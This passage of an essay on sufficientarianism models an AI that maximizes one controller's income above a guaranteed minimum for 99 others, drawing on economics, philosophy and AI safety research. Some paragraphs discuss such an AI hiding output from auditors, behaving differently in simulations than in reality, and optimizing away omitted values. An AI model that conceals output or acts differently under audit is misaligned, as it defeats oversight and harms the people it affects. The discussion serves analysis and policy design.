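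The multiplier also shows what happens if falling below the minimum carries a penalty instead of being ruled out. Suppose the AI's objective loses p for each unit someone falls below 5. If p is 1.2, the penalty for withholding a unit is larger than the gain, so each of the 99 gets 5. If p is 0.8, the best plan is to give them nothing and accept the penalty. No value of p gives any of them more than 5, because the penalty stops at the threshold. Knight's weighted view resembles this penalty, but it also includes aims that apply above the threshold.

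### When paying more is worthwhile

The derivation assumes that output doesn't depend on how people share it. If better-paid people produce more, the controller may gain by paying more than the minimum. Suppose giving an extra unit to someone who already has x units raises output by 6/x units. At an income of 5, an extra unit brings in 1.2 units, so the controller profits from paying it. At an income of 6, it brings in 1 unit, so the controller gains nothing by paying more and stops there.

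Employers sometimes behave this way. Fehr, Goette and Zehnder, in *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*, argue that a significant share of people care about fairness and so work harder when an employer treats them well. But this kind of generosity has a limit. If the AI's contribution to output grew tenfold and the workers' response to pay did not change, they would still get 6. If the AI did all the work, raising people's incomes would add nothing to output, and they would get 5.

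### Uncertain delivery

An AI that cannot control incomes precisely has to aim above the minimum. Suppose each person's income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and each person must have a 95 percent chance of receiving at least 5. The average then has to be 5 + 1.645 × 0.5, or about 5.8. This costs the controller about 81 units a year more than giving everyone exactly 5, and about five of the 99 people still fall short in a typical year. If incomes vary independently, a 95 percent chance that nobody falls short would require an average of about 6.6.

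This margin shrinks as the AI improves. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average for the individual guarantee falls to about 5.2. People would lose income because the AI had become better at delivering it, although fewer would suffer a large shortfall.

The wording of the guarantee also matters, because a rule that requires only that the 99 have 5 units on average lets the AI give 98 of them slightly more and one of them nothing. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI safety, where a system can stay within a limit on expected total harm and still take isolated unsafe actions. The paper's remedy is to turn the total limit into a limit on each action. The equivalent here is a minimum for each person in each year.

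### Two objectives that include other people

An AI's objective might also give some value to the incomes of the 99. Whether they then share in growth depends on how the objective values both their incomes and the controller's.

The first objective is c + k(ln x₁ + … + ln x₉₉), where k is a fixed number. A unit for the controller is always worth 1, while a unit for someone who has x is worth k/x, which falls to 1 when x reaches k. If there is enough output, the AI therefore gives each of the 99 the larger of k and the minimum, f, and gives the controller the rest. The result is distribution C when k is 8 and distribution A when k is 3. When k is 3, the concern for others only reduces the loss in the objective from raising the minimum, which starts at 0.4 per unit given instead of 1.

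If the objective is 99 ln c + (ln x₁ + … + ln x₉₉), an extra unit for the controller is worth 99/c, which falls as the controller gets richer. Without the minimum, the best plan equalizes 99/c and 1/x, so c is 99 times x. The controller gets half of output Y, and the other 99 people get Y/198 each. The minimum of 5 therefore binds only when output is below 990 units.

| Objective, with a minimum of 5 | Each of the 99, output 1,000 | Controller, output 1,000 | Each of the 99, output 10,000 | Controller, output 10,000 |
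|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 505 | 5 | 9,505 |
| c + 3 × sum of others' logs | 5 | 505 | 5 | 9,505 |
| c + 8 × sum of others' logs | 8 | 208 | 8 | 9,208 |
| 99 ln c + sum of others' logs | 5.05 | 500 | 50.5 | 5,000 |

At an output of 1,000, the last objective looks less generous than the third and gives almost the same results as pure self-interest. At 10,000, it gives each of the 99 ten times as much as the first objective does. Someone who observed the community only at the lower output could easily misjudge which objective the AI had.

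Taking the logarithm of the controller's income does not help by itself. An AI that maximizes ln c and places no value on other people's incomes will choose distribution A, because whatever raises c also raises ln c.

### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a more general version of this problem, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof uses the same swap as the derivation above. If an omitted attribute were above its lowest value, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something in the objective.

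One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, but tells the system to pursue only the first two. In the model, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. If scores cannot go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of the first two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.

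Ending at the lowest value need not be a disaster. Another theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which it is, including that the lowest value of some omitted attribute is bad enough. In the 100-person community, the omitted attributes are the incomes of the 99, and the minimum is their lowest value. A minimum of 5 therefore prevents much worse outcomes, even though everyone ends up there. This is a good reason to have a minimum and to care a lot about its level.

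The comparison is limited because the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model harms the person who wrote its objective, by neglecting other things that person wanted. A selfish controller who tells an AI to maximize c gets exactly what they wanted, so the result is the kind of mistake the model describes only if the objective was supposed to serve the whole community.

This affects which of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solutions would work. One is to keep the omitted attributes at their starting values. If the 99 each had 7 units before the AI arrived, this would protect the 7 units but give them no share of growth. Another is to have a person regularly revise the objective to include whatever matters most at that point. They showed that combining the two methods gives the best outcome under certain assumptions about preferences and resources. But somebody must be willing and able to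 make the revisions, and the 99 cannot make them if the AI takes instructions only from the controller. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper with work on a different approach, limiting how powerfully a system optimizes.

### Training systems to use the whole allowance

A similar result holds for safety limits in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that must keep expected harm, such as damage from collisions, within a limit. It proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward would break the limit, the best permitted policy reaches the limit exactly. If that policy stayed below the limit, the system could switch to a highest-reward policy a small fraction of the time, earn more reward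 and still stay within the limit.

The condition holds in the 100-person community because without a minimum the controller's AI would take all 1,000 units. For a single person with a guaranteed expected income of 5, the theorem implies that the best policy gives that person exactly 5 in expectation.

However, trained systems do not always find the best policy. Fan and colleagues note that standard methods often stop short of the limit. To correct this, they designed a method that pushes the system towards the limit from either side, reducing the limited quantity when it is too high and letting it rise when there is room. In a simulated navigation task, their method earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with.

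A robot that has to cross a room performs worse than it could if it leaves part of its allowance unused. In the example, the unused allowance is income that someone receives above the minimum. If poor training were the only reason people got 5.5 units instead of 5, better training would remove the extra half unit. Fan and colleagues add that unused allowance does not always reduce the system's reward. It does so only where reward and cost rise together, as the controller's share and other people's losses do here.

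### Language models as allocators

Language models are a less obvious fit for the derivation, because developers do not normally train them to maximize one person's income. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models distribute opportunities. Each model assigned a series of questions to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of very different ability. Each question counted as a benefit to the recipient, like an offer of work. Giving most of the questions to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, but left few for the others.

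Shi and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality in the number of questions each recipient got, and the return on cost to measure efficiency. The table compares the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Inequality (Gini) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 language models | 0.36 to 0.59 | 35 to 69 |
| Random choice | 0.18 | 34 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest questions | 0.04 | 39 |
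| The recipients with the best returns so far | 0.75 | 122 |

Shi and colleagues concluded that most models favour efficiency over equality. Every model produced more inequality than random choice, but none came close to the efficiency of the rule that picked the best performers. Fifteen of the 20 scored below random choice on a combined measure of fairness and efficiency. These models were therefore poor at optimizing for either aim. Limiting the length of their answers, which left less room for reasoning, made them favour efficiency more, while threats or temptations in the prompt could make them distribute more equally.

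The experiment had no guaranteed minimum, so it can't show whether a model would hold recipients at one. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may allocate differently. Researchers have also begun to ask models to judge allocations as if they were participants, and *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares such judgments with those of people who saw the same cases. But a model that judges a division unfair might still choose it when instructed to maximize the controller's share. A more direct test would give a model that instruction along with a minimum, and then increase output.

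### Schools near the pass mark

Thresholds can strongly affect people's behaviour, though not always by holding everyone at the threshold. In 2002 the US law No Child Left Behind made schools accountable for how many pupils passed state tests. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the effects of this law and a similar local reform of 1996 on pupils in Chicago's public schools. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

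This is what one would expect if teachers concentrated on pupils close to passing. But the schools were following something like the headcount rule, whereas a guarantee for everyone would not let an AI abandon the people who are hardest to help. In both cases, some improvements don't count toward the measure, and people go without them.

The education research centre C-SAIL recommends scoring schools on an index with as many performance categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. With many categories, almost any improvement brings a pupil closer to a threshold that would raise the school's score. An income guarantee with several rising thresholds would work similarly, but if the highest threshold were fixed, the controller would keep all growth beyond it.

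### Wages at and above the legal minimum

A minimum wage is closer to the example, because employers must pay it to everyone it covers and keep what they do not pay out. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, Cengiz, Dube and colleagues studied 138 increases in US state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. After an increase, the number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell by 1.8 percent of total employment, while the number paying the minimum or up to $4 more rose by 2.1 percent of total employment. The number of low-wage jobs stayed essentially the same, so employers mostly raised pay instead of cutting jobs.

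Many of the new jobs paid almost exactly the minimum, as the derivation predicts. Some employers also raised wages that were already above it. These spillovers extended up to $3 above the minimum and made up about 40 percent of the total wage gain. Cengiz and colleagues found no clear effect further up the wage scale.

Cengiz and colleagues found spillovers among people who already had jobs, but no evidence of them among new entrants. They suggest that employers were responding to workers' concern about how their pay compared with their colleagues'. An experienced cook who earns a dollar more than a new dishwasher may expect to keep that difference when the dishwasher gets a rise. This effect would do little for the 99 if they all received the same guaranteed income and had no jobs, because they would have no pay differences to preserve.

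Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, tested the prediction more directly. They assigned 240 students in Zurich to play firms and workers for money. In each round, a firm could offer one wage to three workers, and each worker stated the lowest wage they would accept. A worker who refused earned nothing. In half the sessions, the researchers introduced a minimum wage of 220 points after 15 rounds. If everyone had cared only about money, the firms would have paid almost nothing before the change and exactly 220 after it.

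| | Before the minimum | With a minimum of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 188 | 238 |
| Wages above 220 | 8% | 93% |
| Wages exactly at 220 | – | 7% |
| Firms' most profitable wage, on average | 177 | 233 |

Almost no wages were exactly at the minimum of 220, even though nearly all had been below it before. This was because workers had become more demanding. Only 9 percent of their lowest acceptable wages were 220 or higher without a minimum, but 49 percent were above 220 with it. Falk and colleagues argue that a wage of 220 seems generous when a firm could have paid less, but unfair when the law forces the firm to pay it. After the minimum was removed in sessions that had begun with it, wages fell but stayed well above those in sessions that had not yet had one.

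This doesn't refute the derivation. The firms paid close to the most profitable wage in both conditions, so they were behaving much like optimizers. They exceeded the legal minimum because workers' willingness to refuse had come to limit how little the firms could profitably pay. If a worker refused, the firm lost what that worker would have produced.

The 99 would have no such leverage if the AI produced everything without them. Someone who turned down 5 units as insultingly low would save the controller 5 units. They might still resent the offer more as output grew. Falk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one player offered another 2 out of 10 dollars. The second player refused 44 percent of these offers when the first could have offered an equal split instead, but only 9 percent when the alternative was to offer nothing. By that reasoning, an income of 5 would seem less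 fair at an output of 10,000 than at 1,000. But to get more, the 99 would need to be able to withhold something the controller wanted, such as land, cooperation or political support.

### Indexed minimums, fixed shares and concave objectives

The simplest remedy is to make the minimum rise with average income. If the average is Y/100 and everyone must have at least half of it, the minimum is Y/200, or 5 units at an output of 1,000 and 50 at 10,000. An AI that maximizes c will still hold people exactly at this rising minimum.

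The choice of average matters. Many official poverty lines are set relative to the median, the income of the person in the middle. In the 100-person community, that person is one of the 99. If each of the 99 had 1 unit, a minimum of 60 percent of the median would be 0.6 units, and everyone would be above it. An AI could therefore meet such a standard by making the 99 equally poor.

Another remedy reserves a fixed share of output for the 99. A share of 49.5 percent, divided equally, gives each of them the same amount as a minimum set at half the average. But the rule has to specify the division, since an AI that maximizes c has no reason to prefer equal division to giving it all to one person. Both remedies also give each of the 99 less than 5 units when output drops below 1,000. A better rule would guarantee each person 5 units and then add a share of the surplus. In distribution C, the 99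 receive 59.4 percent of the surplus. At an output of 10,000, the same percentage of the surplus would bring each of them to 62 units in total.

A concave objective, in which each further unit for the same person counts for less, changes what the AI pursues instead of adding a constraint. One example is 99 ln c + (ln x₁ + … + ln x₉₉). Cato and Chung (2023), in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, defend a related measure that keeps a threshold. It adds up everyone's well-being on a curve. Below the threshold, each extra unit counts for more than the one before, and above it, for less. Once everyone has enough, the next unit therefore does most good when it goes to whoever has least, and the best division of a fixed output is B. When there is too little for everyone, the measure favours bringing as many people as possible up to the threshold, so it is open to the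 same objections as the headcount rule.

The table compares the remedies, assuming that the rule does not change how much the community produces and that the 99 divide any common share equally.

| Rule | Each of the 99, output 800 | Output 1,000 | Output 10,000 | Controller's part of each extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Minimum of half the average | 4 | 5 | 50 | 50.5% |
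| 49.5% of output | 4 | 5 | 50 | 50.5% |
| 5 units plus 59.4% of the surplus | 6.8 | 8 | 62 | 40.6% |
| 99 ln c + sum of others' logs, minimum of 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 50.5 | 50% above an output of 990 |

The incentive to produce more weakens as the controller's share of each extra unit shrinks. Indexed minimums and fixed shares also give an AI that maximizes c a reason to hide output. Under either rule in the table, the controller keeps 0.495 more units for each unit the AI doesn't report. An AI whose objective includes other people's incomes has no such reason, because it doesn't treat their gains as a loss.

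However, an outsider can check payments more easily than objectives. A tax office can find out whether each person received 50 units, but at an output of 1,000 the concave objective gives people only 0.05 units more than pure self-interest does. Auditors could tell the two apart by running the AI in simulations at much higher output, if the AI behaved the same in simulations as in reality. The controller could also replace a concave objective after the audit. A legal minimum tied to average income, and never below 5 units, would still protect the 99, as long as someone other than the controller measured the output.

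## Positional goods and how inequality above the threshold erodes it

An income of five units a year may be enough when the average is 10 but too little when it is 100. Some things that people need become harder to get as others grow richer, because the supply cannot expand or because people are expected to have more. The controller's gains could therefore push the other 99 below the threshold even if their income stays the same.

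### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into two parts. The material economy produces things that workers can make more and more efficiently, such as most manufactured goods. The positional economy covers things that are scarce for physical or social reasons, or that crowding spoils. His examples include Old Master paintings, leisure land and leadership jobs. Hirsch never gave a neat definition, but Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs one in *What is a positional good?*: positional goods are scarce goods whose supply, at least for some time, can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality.

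When more people want such a good, Hirsch expected one of three results. The good may get worse through crowding, as when a quiet suburb fills up and becomes noisy. It may go to the highest bidder, as leisure land does. Or it may become harder to qualify for, as when applicants for the best jobs need more years of education than their parents did for the same posts. He concluded that growth would disappoint people once it had met their basic needs. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected that Hirsch wrongly reduced growth to rising prices for scarce positional goods. Growth does more than that, since it also brings vaccines and washing machines, but it cannot increase the supply of positional goods such as seafront land.

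Suppose the 100-person community has 100 equal plots of land to rent, and everyone spends a fifth of their income on land.

| Distribution | Rent per plot | Plots for each of the 99 | Plots for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| A's rule, output of 10,000 | 20 | 0.05 | 95.05 |
| Equal shares, output of 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Under A's rule, each of the 99 has 5 units before and after the growth and spends 1 unit on land, but after the growth that unit rents only a tenth as much land. Each would need 50 units to rent half a plot again. Rents are just as high in the last row, but nobody there is short of land, so the damage comes from how income is divided and not from growth alone.

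The calculation assumes that the controller keeps wanting more land. A person with 9,505 units might not want a bigger garden, but an AI needs land for data centres and power stations, and the controller could outbid the 99 for that too.

### Goods whose value depends on rank

Philosophers mostly use a different definition, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift published in 2006. Under it, a good is positional if its absolute value to a person depends on that person's place in its distribution. Education is positional as a route to a job, because a degree helps less when other applicants have better ones. A lawyer helps less if the opposing side has a better lawyer. Even health is partly positional, since healthier rivals for a job can work longer hours.

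Brighouse and Swift concluded that if an advantage for some people reduces the value of what others have, removing it helps the others, even if nobody receives what the better-off lose. Prioritarians, and sometimes sufficientarians, would therefore have a reason to level down.

Tyssedal argues that this is false as a general claim. If ten people want three attractive jobs, and the jobs go to the three with the most education, a government can narrow the gaps in education without changing who gets the jobs, as long as the order stays the same. If it makes everyone's education equal, employers have to choose in some other way, and seven people still miss out.

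Land is different, because people can bid for small amounts of it. If a fire destroyed 9,000 of the controller's 9,505 units, the rent per plot would fall from 20 to 2 and each of the 99 could afford half a plot again. Levelling down can therefore help people when a good is divisible and sold by bidding, but it may do nothing when a fixed number of places goes to the highest-ranked people.

Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, adds that growth may help the worse off more than levelling down. If equalizing education opened five jobs to less educated people but prevented the creation of six others they could have had, it would fail by its own standard. Freiman also denies that a community has a fixed amount of status. The soprano Maria Callas demanded a dollar more than the second-best-paid singer at any opera house where she performed, which hurt other singers but hardly affected lawyers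 or athletes. People compare themselves within professions, softball leagues and pub quizzes, and a richer society can support more of these.

Another option is to weaken the link between rank and reward. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass 2023) cites the philosopher Debra Satz's observation that in Sweden people can rise to high political office through experience in trade unions, so an elite degree matters less there. These replies work well for jobs and prestige but help less with housing.

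### Linen shirts and the cost of taking part

A good can also become necessary because most people have it. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith counted as necessaries whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people, even the poorest, to be without. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in Smith's time a day-labourer in most of Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Leather shoes were a necessity for both sexes in England, for men but not women in Scotland, and for neither in France.

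Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, used Smith's example to settle a dispute about whether poverty is absolute or relative. Sen argued that the capability to avoid shame is absolute, because the labourer wants to avoid shame altogether, but the clothes this takes depend on what other people wear. The same applies to needs other than avoiding shame. If most families own cars, bus services may be poor, and a family without a car can be stranded in a way it would not have been in a poorer country. If most households own freezers, shops may change so that it is hard to manage without one.

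Measured poverty can differ greatly depending on whether the standard is fixed or moving. Sen reports that, by one fixed standard, poverty among the working class of York fell from 31 percent in 1936 to under 3 percent in 1951. Yet the sociologist Peter Townsend found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960, using a line 40 percent above the basic rate of national assistance, plus rent.

To see how a moving standard affects the 99, suppose that taking full part in society requires 2 units plus 30% of average income. The 2 units cover things like food, whose cost in this example doesn't depend on what others have.

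| Output | Average income | Requirement | Shortfall of a person with 5 | Controller's income if the 99 get exactly the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 505 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 1,208 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 32 | 27 | 6,832 |

At an output of 1,000, distribution A just meets the requirement. When output grows tenfold and the controller keeps the increase, each of the 99 falls 27 units short without losing any income. The community can afford to prevent this, since raising all of them to 32 would still leave the controller more than 13 times as rich as before the growth.

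However, the formula uses the mean, which is 100 only because of one person's income. Smith's labourer needed a linen shirt because ordinary people wore them. If customs follow what the typical person has, the formula should use 5 under A's rule, which makes the requirement 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5. The 99 would then have enough, because they would not be ashamed to lack what only the controller owns.

The controller's spending could still affect rents and the services available. A landlord cares about the highest bid, and a shop or clinic may close if most of the spending power belongs to one customer with other tastes. Sen warned that neither average income nor the current income distribution captures how requirements change. The 0.3 therefore combines several effects, and income as concentrated as A's would probably strengthen the effect on prices and weaken the effect on customs.

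### Evidence that other people's incomes matter

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, students and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two societies with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Far fewer chose a shorter holiday that was still longer than other people's. These were hypothetical choices by an unusual group, but they suggest that rank matters much more for some goods than for others.

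Evidence from actual incomes supports the same conclusion. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer matched responses to an American survey of well-being with average earnings in the respondents' local areas, each of which had at least 100,000 people. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income.

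In an experiment for *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues sent a random selection of University of California employees a message about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. They later surveyed both employees who had received the message and employees who hadn't. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the message reduced satisfaction and made people more likely to plan to look for another job. It had no clear effect on those paid above the median.

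Neither result shows that anyone fell below a threshold, since a university employee can resent a colleague's salary and still have enough. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse came closer to measuring need in *Trickle-Down Consumption* (2016), a study of household spending across US states starting in the early 1980s. Where top incomes rose more, middle-income households spent a larger share of their own incomes, especially on visible goods and on things people buy more of as they get richer. Bertrand and Morse estimated that these households would have saved 2.6 to 3.2 percent more by the mid-2000s if top incomes had grown only as fast as the median. Higher top incomes also went with more reports of financial distress and more personal bankruptcies.

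Some of that spending may have been a choice. Bertrand and Morse argued that rising prices could not fully explain it, so imitation, pressure to keep up, and sellers offering more expensive goods may also have contributed. A sufficientarian would want to know how much of the extra spending people needed to live as they had before.

Averages can also hide who goes without. In an essay published with *Note Biografiche*, a family memoir of Fred Hirsch, his son Donald reports that the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on children's toys between 1968 and 1995. By then they spent about seven times as much as the poorest fifth, whose spending had barely increased.

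### Evidence against a general harm

Nicolas Sommet and colleagues combined 168 studies with 11,389,871 participants in *Nature* in 2025 and found that people in more unequal areas do not report lower well-being (Free Market Alternative, *Individuals in more unequal areas do not report lower subjective well-being*, 2025). This is evidence against the view that large gaps harm everyone below the top. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (2025), gives two exceptions. Inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income samples, and with lower well-being where inflation was high but higher well-being where inflation was low. Sommet and colleagues confirmed these exceptions in polling data on up to two million people, though they rated 80 percent of the original studies as at high risk of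 bias.

An earlier review, *Income inequality and mental illness-related morbidity and resilience*, had found a small effect. Nine studies linked inequality to more mental illness, ten had mixed results and eight found no link. The combined effect was 0.06 standard deviations for any mental disorder and 0.12 for depression.

Evidence about rank at work is stronger. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* (Deveaux 2017) describes a study of more than 18,000 British civil servants that began in 1967. None of the men was poor, but those in the lower grades had three times as much heart disease as those at the top. Differences in age, smoking and obesity explained only part of the gap. The researchers attributed much of it to stress and a lack of control over work, so the gap might persist if pay were more equal but the chain of command stayed the same.

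The low-income exception matters most for the 99. It suggests that inequality does the most damage to people near the threshold, and an AI that maximizes the controller's share would keep the 99 there. But Sen would not treat reported happiness as the test. He pointed out that a contented peasant may be happier than a grumbling rich man without having a higher standard of living. People who have lost access to land or lawyers may adapt and report being as happy as before, so the *Nature* study does not rule out the mechanism in the moving-threshold calculation. Luttmer's finding does not prove it either, because it also relies on reported happiness.

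### What AI could make plentiful

Positional goods usually have a part that technology can expand and a part that it cannot.

| Good | What AI could make plentiful | What would stay scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Tutoring and course materials | Places at the highest-ranked universities |
| Legal help | Advice, research and drafting | Better representation than one's opponent has |
| Housing | Designs and perhaps cheaper construction | Land in places where people want to live |
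| Care and company | Diagnosis, advice and artificial companions | Other people's time and attention |
| Status | New pursuits in which to excel | The top rank in each of them |

Donald Hirsch gives an early example of the division in education. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) decided to put its course materials online for anyone to use, it emphasized that they were not the same as an MIT education. A free AI tutor could teach the 99 more than MIT once taught its students and still not get them a place there. If AI did all the work, though, a degree would no longer lead to a better job, and competition for places would largely disappear.

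An AI lawyer would help the 99 understand their contracts even if the controller had a better one, but it might not improve their chances of winning a case against the controller. A court could reduce this problem by giving both sides the same system, which is another way to weaken the link between wealth and outcome.

Human attention is unusual because the 99 own nearly all of it. If the controller wanted human musicians, nurses or company, the 99 could charge for their time and rise above 5 units. But any of the 99 who needed a human carer would have to outbid the controller, so the same demand would make some of them richer and leave others without help.

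### Restating the threshold

A sufficientarian can reply that if people with 5 units can no longer take part in society, they don't have enough, and justice requires giving them more. Sen's account supports this reply, since he called poverty "an absolute notion in the space of capabilities". Axelsen and Nielsen define enough by what people can do in each central area of life. Nielsen also argues that views with several such currencies can answer the complaint about unequal benefits better than views with only one.

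Deveaux thinks this reply concedes more than its defenders admit. If large gaps reliably damage health, trust and social mobility, sufficientarians have to treat them as bad in practice, even while denying that they are bad in themselves. Cass goes further on citizenship. The supply of good jobs can grow, but a person's standing as a citizen is relative to that of other citizens, so raising everyone by the same amount does nothing for those who rank below the rest. Having enough standing may simply mean having as much as others, as with votes and political influence.

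Under the moving-threshold formula, every 100 units of growth raises the average by 1 and the requirement by 0.3, so the 99 must receive 29.7 of those units between them. That is close to a fixed share of growth, though less than they would get from a minimum indexed to half the average. A sufficientarian who restates the threshold this way concedes that the controller can no longer cite sufficiency to defend keeping the whole increase.

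But the negative thesis still holds, and it allows a wider gap than the one in A. At an output of 10,000, the controller would have about 214 times as much as each of the others. Egalitarians and sufficientarians would also choose different remedies for Sen's stranded family. A good bus service would satisfy a sufficientarian even if it left everyone's income unchanged.

The restated threshold also raises a problem about extravagant customs. Cass imagines a society so rich that people need cashmere shirts and crocodile-leather shoes to be taken seriously. A person whom others shun for wearing cotton really is excluded. Mark Peacock argues that Sen's approach leaves logical room for the "affluent poor", although Sen thought it absurd to call someone poor for being able to buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two. Changing such a custom would often be cheaper than paying for everyone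 to follow it. A claim to take part in society is therefore not always a claim to more income, and it is strongest where changing attitudes would not help, as with land.

### Prices and access that would decide the matter

The most useful thing to know would be the real value of the coefficient, which is set at 0.3 here. If the other 2 units stayed the same, an income of 5 would remain enough at an average of 100 only if the coefficient were 0.03 or less. At 0.3, cheaper food and clothing could not make up the difference, because the requirement would still be 30 even if they were free.

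Researchers could estimate the coefficient by tracking what the same capabilities cost people on the lowest incomes over time. They would need prices for an hour of human care, competent legal help, the devices needed to deal with banks and public offices, and a secure home within reach of work, family and services. Prices alone would not show when free services are full, so researchers should also record waiting lists, refusals, journey times and how often people on the minimum win comparable court cases.

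They should then compare places where only top incomes rose with places where typical incomes rose too. If the poorest faced higher rents and more exclusion in the first group, a controller's gains could erode the minimum even if no one else's income rose. If this happened only in the second group, the 99 could keep what they had at 5 units as long as only the controller grew richer. The case for giving them more would then have to depend on priority, equality or a claim to share in the gains.

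## Whether wealth above the minimum becomes power over those at it

Even if prices and customs left 5 units worth as much as before, the 99 could still be insecure, because the controller who pays them could stop. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that the controller loses interest, quarrels with the others or leaves the AI to a less generous heir. The payments then have only about an even chance of lasting 35 years. Raising the minimum from 5 units to 50 would make people more comfortable without improving those odds.

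A reliable enough controller could answer this complaint about risk. The philosopher Philip Pettit has a complaint that reliability does not answer.

### Dependence on a kindly master

Pettit draws on a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Its central example is a slave with a gentle master who rarely gives orders. The slave does much as they like, but only because the master allows it. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explained that for the Romans, having a master was enough to make a person unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes freedom as independence that the law secures over a standard range of choices, whatever other people want. He calls any shortfall in this independence domination.

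On this view, it matters why the 99 receive their 5 units. If the controller could tell the AI to stop paying, the controller dominates them even without ever doing so. If a law fixes the payment and a court outside the controller's influence enforces it, the 99 still receive 5 units but are independent in this respect.

Elizabeth Anderson reached a similar position in 1999 while criticizing egalitarians who want to even out good and bad luck. She sees equality as a relationship in which nobody lives at the mercy of another's will and people settle common matters as equals. This requires that everyone have, throughout life, enough to escape oppression and take part in society as an equal citizen, including food, medical care, education, political rights and access to the means of production, but it doesn't require equal incomes. People must also be able to claim these things without grovelling,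 so a minimum that the controller pays as a favour would fail Anderson's test however large it was.

A sufficientarian can accept all this by holding that people have enough only if nobody can take it away at will. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, extend the idea to politics. They argue that everyone should have enough of a say, which normally means equal votes because the value of one person's political influence depends on how much others have. They also think sufficiency explains the value of democracy better than equality does, since a community in which nobody votes gives everyone an equal say without giving anyone enough.

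*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* treats Anderson's theory as a revised sufficiency view and objects that such views still include the negative thesis. This objection is weaker if the threshold includes independence. Whether the controller may keep 505 units then depends on whether that much wealth gives its owner power over the others.

However, the demand for independence can be too strong. Enough people acting together could overpower almost anyone, so nobody would be free if the mere possibility of interference removed freedom. Pettit discusses a challenge from Niko Kolodny, who thinks the underlying complaint is about being subordinate to another person. The two accounts agree about the controller, who is one identifiable person with power over 99 others. They could disagree about an AI that answered to thousands of small shareholders.

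### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known attempt to measure the political influence of the well-off is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions that asked Americans between 1981 and 2002 about specific changes in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which side powerful interest groups took. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

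The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own, but their influence fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18 percent of the policy changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45 percent of those that four in five favoured.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the other 185 proposals, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir pointed out that the original statistical model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

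Gilens answered that if people get what they want only when the affluent agree, they have democracy by coincidence, which is close to Pettit's point about the kindly master. But the 53 to 47 split suggests that the middle often wins even when the affluent disagree, so the American data do not show that the affluent simply rule.

Later research found similar patterns in countries where private donations matter less. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer studied German policy from 1980 to 2013 and found that it followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer citizens. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, by Persson and Sundell, compared many countries and found a small advantage for the rich. Part of that advantage may exist because politicians are well off and educated, or because poorer people vote less. If so, limits on donations would do little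 to reduce that part.

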